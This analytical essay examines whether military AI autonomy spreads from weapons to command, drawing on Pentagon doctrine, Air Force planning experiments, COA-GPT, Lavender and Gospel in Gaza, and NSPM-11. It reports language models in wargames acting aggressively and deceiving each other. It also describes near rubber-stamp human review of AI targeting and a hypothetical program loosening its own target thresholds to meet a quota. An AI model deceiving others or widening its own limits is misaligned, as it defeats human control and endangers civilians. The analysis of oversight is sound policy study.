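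The organizations are separate, but their leadership overlaps. Owen West, who leads the effort to create the command, took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which launched the orchestrator contest. He will know what that software can do, so he may want it for the new command. Mission statements record what officials agreed at the start, and a four-star headquarters with thousands of drones could soon ask for its own planning software.

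### Targeting doctrine that the public cannot read

The two kinds of autonomy also fall under different documents. Directive 3000.09 governs how the department develops and uses autonomous weapons, while joint targeting doctrine sets out how staffs should decide what to attack. The military approved the April 2026 edition of that doctrine without announcing it. The text is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the newest public edition dates from 2018. Knowledge of the 2026 edition outside the military therefore depends on the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June.

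The passage about AI initiating actions under human monitoring comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

The same document also warns the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight," and acknowledges that depending on AI alone raises moral and legal problems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting says automation is no replacement for human thinking, and makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever tools they use. Setting priorities is one of the decisions that define command-level autonomy, and the doctrine leaves it to people.

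The Pentagon official who assured Bloomberg that humans stay in the loop for "critical operational decisions" did not define "critical," and what the assurance covers depends on that definition. Choosing the target of a strike surely counts, but choosing which of 1,000 recommendations a staff sees first might not, even though it can determine which targets the force attacks. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officer, said the revision took several years and drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future threats.

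The doctrine partly supports both views. Its rules for staffs are separate from those for weapons, and a change to one document does not automatically change the other. But the doctrine's argument from speed is also the main argument for the step-by-step view. The passages Bloomberg quoted do not show whether the authors expected war to become faster because of autonomous weapons, missiles, or the enemy's planning software. Publishing the text might settle this.

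### Chinese writers and a NATO purchase

Chinese military writers use "intelligentized" to describe a form of war in which AI affects everything from weapons to command. Command was a central subject of their debate from early on. Kania found in 2017 that AlphaGo had influenced Chinese strategists and that the Joint Staff Department, a headquarters organization serving China's highest military body, had called for AI in operational planning, command and decision support.

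The Pentagon reached command-level AI by starting with the narrow job of labeling video and adding functions for almost a decade. Chinese strategists started from the idea that a machine might outthink a general. Neither country's interest in command began with a weapon that chose its own targets, although the Chinese writer Chen Hanghui did make the step-by-step argument when forecasting a battlefield singularity. Kania studied what Chinese strategists wrote, and her evidence is almost ten years old, so it is a better guide to where the ideas came from than to what the Chinese military has since bought.

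NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The alliance owns very few weapons, because its members keep and pay for their own. But its headquarters still have to combine reports from many countries and plan for forces they do not own, which is reason enough to want such software. The purchase shows that command software can spread without autonomous weapons. However, an American company had developed the product for the US military, so NATO is not an independent case of a military developing such software.

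### Where the tracks share suppliers, data and money

The separation looks weakest in the supply of technology. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight companies with agreements to run their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Most of them are not traditional weapon makers, which fits the separate-track view. But one entry to the orchestrator contest uses an OpenAI model to translate spoken orders, and Elon Musk's companies also joined that contest. A better language model could therefore improve drone control and staff work at about the same time.

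However, shared suppliers are weak evidence that autonomy in weapons leads to autonomy in command. An army may buy trucks and ambulances from one manufacturer without the trucks creating a need for ambulances. Progress in commercial AI could advance both kinds of autonomy at once, and an observer might wrongly conclude that one had caused the other.

Shared data is a more serious problem for the separate-track view. The Army is testing a network called Next Generation Command and Control with two divisions. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division described a "shared data layer" that every level can use, in an interview for *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026). Information goes up to the division's commander, and decisions go back down to the drones and artillery. Osborn claims this now takes milliseconds, but Rangel said only that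 it was faster and more accurate than before. On a network like this, the same report can guide both the commander's plan and the drone's attack, even if different offices bought the planning software and the drone.

Drone programs also pay for software that directs forces. In March 2026, the CDAO invited companies to submit proposals for Swarm Forge, the swarm project, including ways to handle the "command, control, and collaboration of autonomous systems" under "meaningful human command" (CDAO, 2026). *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reported in June that the CDAO had picked 25 companies for Swarm Forge's second trial only weeks before it launched Agent Network. The two projects could easily exchange software, since Hegseth told the CDAO to make data, models and other common tools from each project available across the department.

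So far, drone programs have asked for software that directs drones, while the agents that help staffs plan come from the AI office and the regional commands. Funding could change that. The administration requested nearly $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, according to *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026), and the official acting as Pentagon comptroller said the group was also "working on integration." Congress may approve less, but if the group received the full sum and spent 3% of it on software to coordinate its drones, that would be $1.65 billion in one year, more than the $1.3 billion ceiling on Maven's entire contract.

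## Can AI do staff work without autonomous weapons?

A headquarters can buy planning software without owning any autonomous weapons, but the software affects command only if it can plan. DART, a program from the Gulf War, could only do scheduling and could not have read a general's order. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of ordinary text, so it can read an order written for people and draft an answer. Companies are already adapting such models for headquarters. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, describe how Scale AI built Defense Llama on Llama 3, a general-purpose model from Meta, and promoted it for planning military operations.

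If general-purpose models can plan, militaries could develop command-level AI without first building autonomous weapons, because a language model doesn't need drones that recognize trucks in order to learn. But drafting plans is only part of staff work. A staff also helps the commander choose between plans and keeps the operation going when the enemy does something unexpected, and a program that drafts excellent plans could still do these other tasks poorly.

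### How a language model drafts a plan

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe an early planner that they built at the US Army Research Laboratory and tested on a simulated river crossing. They used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 without training them for the task. They began by giving the model written instructions to act as a commander's assistant, which included short excerpts from military doctrine and a list of the orders it could give. It could order a unit to move to a point on the map and fight whatever it met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.

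The model then received the mission, which was to cross the river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. It also received the positions of four bridges and the type and location of every unit. Some versions received a map image too. The model wrote a course of action with a name, an explanation of why the plan was feasible and worth the risk, and one order for each friendly unit. Software drew the plan on a map so that a person could ask for changes in plain English. After the person approved it, a modified version of the video game StarCraft II played out the battle several times and scored the result.

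Planning tools can also rank their options before a person sees them. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that two companies' tools in an Air Force experiment ranked options this way, based on the situation and the commander's intent.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without human advice, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI programs built for the same scenario. One of those programs took 112,000 simulated battles to train, while COA-GPT produced a plan within seconds. After human advice, the best version scored on average 3.4% lower than a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

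This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can draft a plan without first learning from weapons, but weaker evidence that it plans well. The human advice was the same two instructions each time, and they supplied much of the plan. One sent the friendly aircraft against the enemy's aircraft, and the other split most of the ground force into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery. The enemy also waited in fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, so it could not respond to a clever plan or exploit a bad one.

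The scoring also involved a command decision. A plan gained 10 points for each enemy unit it destroyed and lost 10 for each friendly unit it lost, so a one-for-one trade left the score unchanged. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the human expert, who also destroyed the most enemy units. If the researchers had deducted 20 points for each friendly loss, the human's lead would have been larger. A commander short of troops might well have preferred that scoring.

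### Eight seconds against sixteen minutes

The US Air Force has compared planning tools with military personnel in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The team developing the service's Advanced Battle Management System, a network for directing forces, led the tests in Las Vegas with the Air Force Research Laboratory and a training squadron. Companies and a military software team wrote the tools. The Air Force claimed that in the first experiment, in April 2025, AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. The next two experiments produced more detailed figures.

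| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose weapons for a set of targets | Draft courses of action for varied problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship |
| People without AI | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| AI tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Quality, as the Air Force judged it | AI "on par" with people; 70% valid in one case | 48% workable for people; 97% for the best AI tool |

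In DASH 2, people took more than five minutes per option and the software took less than a second, according to calculations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That made the software about 400 times as fast. But the task was battle management, which is much like matching drones to the bridge and the radar.

Officials disagreed about the quality of the AI's recommendations. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* said the software was as accurate as people, and that one adjustment would have raised a tool's valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the tests, told reporters that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable." The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise,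 Despite Hallucinations* quoted his example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. An officer could easily miss that mistake, because the weapon might suit the target in clear weather.

Both accounts could be right, since people also write flawed plans. But at the same accuracy, software would produce more flawed plans because it writes far more plans overall. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the solutions to each problem would be wrong. An officer who spent 30 seconds checking each of the 300 would need two and a half hours, while people could write three options of their own in 16 minutes. In practice, the officer would probably read only the first few, so how the software ranked its solutions would matter more than how fast it produced them.

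DASH 3 came closer to the work of a staff. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, Henley reports that American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The gap between 97% and 48% compares the best AI tool with the overall result for people, and the scenario put those people at a disadvantage. In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team running the tests, told Breaking Defense that his team had deliberately taken them outside their normal training. Most were used to air operations, but they had to solve problems across air, sea, space and electronic warfare under time pressure. They often forgot or misremembered the roughly 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material they worked from.

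The developers of the best tool had adjusted the briefing's spreadsheets and translated its written passages into a form the software could handle, while the people had no such help. In a war, somebody would have to repeat this whenever the data changed, and the 19-minute comparison may leave out much of the work. Organizers also added the effects of weather by hand, even though weather had caused trouble in DASH 2.

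Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action was one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces could carry out. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who used the tools, called some of their plans "about 80% solutions" and a useful starting point. The Air Force, which wants the software, judged the plans itself and did not name the companies. Its figures count the workable plans but do not measure how many would have beaten an enemy who reacted.

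In May 2026 the Air Force combined several of these steps in an experiment. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one tool identified possible targets, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third drafted courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but could do five or six in that time with AI. Ohlund said early results again showed faster decisions, though analysts had not finished with the data. If the first tool mistook a hospital for a depot, the other two could still produce a well-made plan to attack it.

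### Can the software choose as well as draft?

Thunderforge, the Pentagon's most ambitious planning project, is intended for work well above the level of battle management. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, to build it for the US commands in the Pacific and Europe. According to Defense One (2025), the system would combine language models with simulations and wargames to help with "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment." Thunderforge was meant to assist with this operational and strategic work without first being used to direct a swarm.

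Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported in May that the Pacific command was about to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. This shows that a senior headquarters wanted AI for campaign planning, but not whether the plans were good. The quality of a campaign plan is much harder to measure than whether a missile suits a target.

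Choosing between workable plans also requires priorities. At the river, one plan might destroy the bridge tonight and lose forty drones, while another might take two days and lose five. Which is better depends on how many drones it is worth losing to destroy the bridge sooner. DASH 3 tested whether options were workable, and both of these plans would pass that test.

Wargame studies give some idea of how language models choose when force is only one option. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 214 national security experts, and had language models simulate such teams. The people and the models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play rival leaders in nuclear crises.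 The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about each other's beliefs, which suggests considerable strategic skill. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

We can't predict from these games what a model would recommend in a real headquarters, because the rules and instructions shape its choices and nobody dies if it is wrong. But the games show why speed and judgment need separate tests. A model can produce a detailed, persuasive case for escalation in seconds, and it could get a top score in an exercise that counts workable options.

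Erskine and Miller worry that fluent answers make people too willing to defer. They argue that language models only imitate deliberation, predicting text without seeking the truth. That is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation as proof that it weighed the risks. But the plan itself may still be good, and the best tool in DASH 3 produced mostly workable plans.

People catch errors more easily when the task is narrow. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the Air Force's battle management programs, argued for limited uses in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, because operators would still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. An experienced officer can spot the mistake in a plan that uses an infrared weapon under cloud, but fewer people could tell at a glance that a plan for the whole Pacific had put too much fuel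 on the wrong island. General-purpose models may therefore let software skip the lower levels of command and take on work that is harder to check.

### When the plan stops working

Running an operation as it changes is the ability with the least evidence. COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start of the simulated battle, and the unit followed it until the end. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this may explain the program's heavier losses, since the human expert could adjust orders throughout. They also say COA-GPT could revise its plans during a mission, but their experiment did not test this ability.

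Asking the model for a new plan every minute would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the planner receives a report that the radar at the river has moved, and switches a brigade's target from the bridge to the radar. Ten minutes later a second report corrects the first, and the planner switches the target back. Each plan might be the best available at the time, yet the brigade would spend the night turning around. A good staff ignores a small improvement when changing the plan would do more harm than good.

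The Air Force has begun to test such conditions. In July 2026 it ran another DASH experiment, whose scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the operation. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the tests were moving toward ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer." Such problems would test command much better than counting options does, but the official account gives no figures for decision quality.

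### Who carries out the orders?

One objection to the separate-track view is that even excellent planning software is only advisory until forces execute its orders automatically. If that is right, command-level AI can develop for a while without autonomous weapons, but it needs them before it can command anything.

The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War* warns of "robot generals" and expects the Air Force's battle network to become able to send firing instructions directly to the forces that would carry them out, largely bypassing people. It also describes a test in August 2020 in which computers in Washington state processed data on simulated enemy forces and sent firing instructions to artillery in Arizona. The whole sequence reportedly took less than 20 seconds.

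Automatic execution is different from weapon-level autonomy. A gun that fires at whatever coordinates it receives does not select its target. If software at headquarters chose the coordinates, that software selected the target, and the gun could be decades old. A planner that bypassed people would therefore need weapons that execute its commands automatically, but they would not have to make any decisions.

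AI might not even need autonomous weapons to exercise command. Generals have always had authority while relying on people to carry out their orders. Suppose a division's commander always approves the plan that software ranks highest, so that the software in effect makes the decisions. A brigade ordered to take a bridge at dawn attacks in the same way whether a colonel or a language model wrote the plan, and its soldiers may not know which one did.

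Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that systems advising commanders may shape lethal decisions without executing them. Software that recommended targets to Israeli forces in Gaza could do this, for example. They would therefore apply stricter oversight to such advice even when a human makes the final decision.

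Authority in an army depends on doctrine and permission as well as hardware. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents. An army could make these changes even if people still operated its weapons by hand.

The objection identifies a real difference, which is that people can refuse. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. A drone that followed orders would have carried on. Human units can stop some bad plans that automated forces would execute. But they are better at catching local mistakes than strategic ones. A captain can see that a road is flooded, but an order to hold a hill may look sensible even if the campaign is a disaster.

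Human units might also make a mediocre planner more useful. In COA-GPT's simulation, units followed their orders exactly, even when the battle changed. Under mission command, soldiers who understood the purpose of the attack could have gone around an ambush or crossed by another bridge. Nobody tested this with COA-GPT, but a planner that produces only broad orders would probably work better with subordinates who can work out the details.

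Fast weapons give an army more reason to buy AI that plans quickly. Suppose AI cuts the time for drafting a plan from 19 minutes to one. If a brigade then needs three hours to reach a bridge, the whole operation takes 181 minutes instead of 199, a saving of 9%. If drones can reach the bridge in ten minutes, it takes 11 minutes instead of 29, a saving of 62%. The saving is the same whether or not the drones choose their own targets, because a piloted drone would arrive just as quickly.

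By the same arithmetic, weapons matter less to campaign planning. Tadross and Jonker say a major plan takes two years. If software cut that to two months, a headquarters would save 22 months, even if its forces then needed several weeks to move by truck and ship.

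## Have the two routes already joined?

A single network can carry a drone's video to headquarters, rank the targets in it and send the drone to attack. On the joined-systems view, the drone and headquarters are parts of one system, so it no longer makes sense to ask whether autonomy in one led to autonomy in the other. This view has the most support where software finds and ranks targets, and the least where people decide the purpose of the fighting.

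### Is the software a weapon?

In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the kill chain itself should count as a weapon system. They start from Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do without an operator, not by what it is made of. Software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and determines when to strike performs the same functions, and they expect it will soon do so without a human in the loop. They conclude that the lethal decision is made in this software, not in the drone. On their view, an autonomous weapon would be any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one."

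Bondar and Mande's proposal would require the Pentagon to extend its testing and accountability requirements for weapons to the software that directs them. They find support in NSPM-11, the June 2026 White House memorandum that ordered the directive's update. The memorandum places accountability at every level of command and requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems. In their paper, Bondar and Mande also urge the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, so the proposal is not meant to slow it down.

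Their reading of the directive is reasonable, and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have moved in a similar direction. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the chair's June 2026 draft, which describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components." Under that description, a program at headquarters that selects the target and a drone that carries the explosive would together be one autonomous weapon.

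The claim that this software will soon act alone is a forecast. CSIS reports that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, although it later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Its best example of a joined system is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map. Delta now keeps drones out of each other's way, helps to tell friend from foe and analyzes live video. Although Delta has joined the data, people still make the decisions. A typical strike with one small piloted drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

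American systems are less connected. Maven gives its users a shared picture of intelligence, but according to CSIS it does not plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time. The Army, Navy and Air Force are each building their own networks, and drone makers supply control software that works only with their own products. In May 2026 the Army held a hackathon to get its systems to exchange data. Bondar and Mande want the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to build one common layer that every service would have to adopt.

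Their proposed definition also leaves out a program that recommends a target and waits for approval, because such a program can't engage anything. CSIS adds that the directive should apply to any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction." That would cover the recommending program, but arguably also one that schedules fuel deliveries to an airfield.

Just Security would keep the Pentagon's existing definitions but state more exactly what they cover. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from "agentic warfare," Scale AI's term for using software agents that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. An agent that drafts three courses of action for a commander is not a weapon in any ordinary sense, but an agent that also sends the firing order might be part of a weapon. Just Security says it is unclear where such agents fit in the definitions, and asks the department to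 classify the agents by how forces use them.

This is the more practical proposal, because a single label for a homing drone and a planning assistant would hide the difference in what they decide. But the Pentagon would have to look at how products are connected as well as at the products themselves. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) recommends examining what a system is connected to and who has to authorize its actions, because equipment such as Patriot can change category with its settings.

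### One approval at the river

Suppose the division at the river buys a connected system. One program scans the drones' video and marks a vehicle on the ramp as a military truck. Another ranks the truck third among forty possible targets, ahead of the radar, and another assigns drone 17 to it. A request for approval appears on an officer's screen. The officer taps a button to approve it, and the drone takes off and homes in on the truck by itself, even if jamming cuts the link.

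Armies already use autonomy in the last part of an attack. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, according to Just Security. Wood and colleagues describe a "last mile" module from the Ukrainian company TAF Drones that is meant to hit a target even if it moves after the link fails. Sari does not count this as target selection, because a person has already chosen what the weapon will hit.

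| Part of the system | What it settles | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition program | This vehicle is a military truck | Which kinds of vehicle count as military |
| Ranking program | The truck comes before the radar | The "military truck" label and the value of each target |
| Assignment program | Drone 17 will attack | The ranking |
| Officer | The attack goes ahead | All of the above, unless there is time to check |
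| Drone | How to reach the truck and when to detonate | The officer's approval |

No single component makes the whole decision to attack the truck. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) uses the term "distributed agency" for decisions spread across several places and networked systems. The officer's approval is the only human act in this sequence, and how much it contributes to the decision depends on the conditions in which the officer gives it.

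With four hundred requests an hour, the officer has nine seconds for each. More time would help only if the officer had more to look at. If the screen shows only a cropped still and the words "military truck, 94%," the officer could study it for a minute without learning that a bus is parked just outside the frame. An officer who can replay the video or call up another drone's camera might find the bus in twenty seconds.

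The officer also needs a workable way to refuse. Refusing is easy if the drone then circles for another look. If it instead flies home with an empty battery, and a superior then asks why the truck got across, the officer will probably approve doubtful cases. It also matters what happens when the officer doesn't answer. If the request expires, the drone leaves the truck alone. But if the drone attacks after ten seconds unless someone stops it, an officer busy with another screen has in effect approved the strike.

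Even a careful officer with plenty of time sees the trucks one by one. Forty justified approvals could use up the night's drones and leave the radar standing. People would have authorized every strike, but the ranking program would have set the division's priorities without anyone approving them. This is a good argument for the joined-systems view, because a rule about individual strikes would not cover the most important decision. The commander could still prevent this by setting the target values personally, or by reviewing the ranking as well as the strikes.

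### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of software nominating targets on a large scale. Wood and colleagues write that Lavender, a system used by the Israeli army, gives each person a risk score based on phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address. Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to find buildings and other structures to strike. A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracks the phones of people already chosen as targets. According to The Conversation, it alerts the army when they return home, often to their families.

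Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets told him that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. It also reported that Israeli intelligence knew Lavender was only 90% accurate in identifying militants.

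In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source described spending about "20 seconds" reviewing each target, just to confirm that the person Lavender had marked was a man. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind the choice.

At that speed, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 90% figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The reported check would have missed most of these mistakes, since a civilian man would pass it. Where's Daddy? would not have caught them either, because it tracked the people Lavender had listed. Both programs also used phone data, so if a militant had given his phone to a cousin, both could have made the same error.

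Longer reviews were possible, since two hundred people spending an hour on each name could have checked the entire list in 23 or 24 eight-hour shifts. The officers' accounts suggest that the army wanted speed. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, they told the Guardian that before the war several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. After October 7, they said, superiors shouted at them to produce more targets. One officer claimed to have added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval." An officer in that position had little time or information, and would have found it hard to refuse.

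The army disputes much of this. In statements quoted by the AI Incident Database, it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says that its analysts must examine each identification independently. Israel also says that a person must approve every strike, and has likened its software to a glorified Excel sheet, according to Wood and colleagues. But the army acknowledged in November 2023 that automatic tools helped it produce targets quickly, and told reporters that AI was selecting many of them in real time, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

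The denials and the testimony could both be partly true, because an army can require independent checks that its officers don't carry out. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. The many articles about Lavender rely on the same few people, so the additional articles add little evidence. But the officers had used the system themselves, and some described their own conduct in unflattering terms. Their testimony is good evidence that very short reviews happened, but not that 20 seconds was the average across the army.

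It is also unclear how much of the bombing started with software. OPB reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, or about 320 a day. The Conversation reported in a headline that Israel's AI could produce 100 bombing targets a day. If both figures are right and the second refers to Gospel, its output in those weeks would account for less than a third of the targets. Lavender and older target lists could have supplied many of the others.

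### What Gaza shows about the order

Machine selection of targets expanded in Gaza while people still carried out the strikes, so it did not depend on autonomous weapons. The reported motive also came from intelligence work. An extract from Abraham's investigation on the website Green Social Thought discusses a book reportedly by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and proposes a machine that could generate thousands of them. Nothing in the extract suggests that Israel needed this machine because its drones had begun choosing their own targets.

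This is evidence against the step-by-step view. Israel had the Harpy decades before Lavender became public, but none of these accounts connects the two.

The joined-systems view fits Gaza better in one respect. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision-support system can become a "de facto" autonomous weapon if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. If the officers' accounts are accurate, Lavender and the strike crews came close to this, even though the weapons did not select the targets. Bondar and Mande are therefore right to look beyond the drone. But their proposed definition would exclude Lavender, the best-known example of the software that worries them, because it could not carry out strikes itself.

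### Who set the limits?

People, not Lavender, decided that Israel should destroy Hamas and, on the officers' account, how many civilians the army could kill in doing so. *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) reports the officers' claim that military officials permitted large numbers of civilian deaths, and Dawn gives the reported figure as 15 to 20 for each junior operative. If officials had set the limit at zero, the army could have used the same software and aircraft to fight a very different campaign.

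Other choices are harder to classify. Somebody had to choose the Lavender score above which a person became a potential target. Lowering that threshold by a few points could add thousands of people to the list, probably with weaker evidence against each of them. Because the threshold looks like a technical setting, an engineer could easily choose it without any commander recognizing the choice as a decision about the war.

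In NATO's targeting procedure, many such choices lie between an objective and a strike. As Sari describes it, the alliance's governing council first decides which sets of targets planners may consider. The commander's guidance then narrows those sets, staffs check and rank the candidates, and the unit that will fire has to confirm that it has found the right target. Sari writes that a machine could in principle take over each activity in the targeting cycle, from detecting targets to confirming them, but that no existing system automates the whole process.

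Software is used more at some steps of this sequence than at others. Blanchard and Bruun find that it already helps nominate and prioritize targets, but they call meaningful AI support for setting the overall goals "more of an aspiration than an actuality." They add that strategic wargaming software may already influence those goals indirectly. A shared network therefore makes the middle steps harder to tell apart, since ranking a target and setting a priority can be the same calculation, but choosing targets is still distinct from choosing objectives.

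The parts can also still work separately. If the ranking program at the river fails, an officer can pick a truck from the video and send a drone after it. If jamming grounds the drones, the staff can use the same program to plan an artillery attack. The army would be slower in both cases, but it could still plan and strike.

Software could take over more of the commander's role if it were allowed to change its own limits. Suppose the division orders its network to destroy thirty trucks a night, and by midnight the network has destroyed only ten. A program built to meet the quota might start nominating vehicles it rated only 70% likely to be military, or accept strikes closer to houses. It would then be deciding how much risk to accept to reach an objective a person had chosen. The officers' accounts of Gaza describe superiors demanding more targets, but they do not describe software changing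 its own limits in this way.

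## Which rules and objections would stop each route?

Most government rules on military autonomy apply to weapons. If autonomy spreads from weapons to command, those rules could slow it near the start. But if command-level AI develops separately, an army could obey them all and still let software set a division's priorities.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's directive requires two senior reviews of an autonomous weapon, on top of the ordinary legal and safety checks. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development starts. Before forces receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They ask whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment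 over the weapon, and whether it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request instructions.

The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in an emergency. Most semi-autonomous weapons don't need them, and neither do supervised defenses such as the Phalanx gun, which protects crewed ships.

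Outsiders know much more about the review procedure than about its results. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was no more open three years later. The public therefore can't tell how often the reviews have stopped or changed a weapon.

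The directive mostly does not cover decision-support software, because a program that only recommends an attack does not itself engage targets. Suppose the division at the river wants drones that hunt any military truck near the crossing. Senior officials would have to approve the drones, but not the program that ranks trucks above the radar, even though it influences every strike that night. The program would come under the directive only if it could also launch the attack, which would arguably make it part of an autonomous weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive does not govern the military's use of AI in general.

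The directive does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, has pointed out. Yet even a defense official misdescribed it, telling NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop." If officials believe this, they may think they already have a safeguard that they would still need to add.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. CSIS points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

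By late November, there was no public sign of a revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Outsiders can still read only the 2023 edition and can't know whether the Pentagon plans to extend the directive to decision support.

According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the revision should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. But the memorandum also directs agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." An official could cite the first passage to extend the reviews to headquarters software, or the second to shorten them for weapons.

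Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried about the second possibility. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire involving systems that recommend targets as well as autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also warned that an accident could lead other countries to restrict American bases or flights over their territory. That would give an adversary a reason to cause one deliberately, by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Horowitz, who was calmer, told NOTUS that the current text was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

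NSPM-11 covers more than the directive does because it applies to AI throughout the military and intelligence agencies, including headquarters. It requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed." It also gave agencies 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI, though some of these may be classified.

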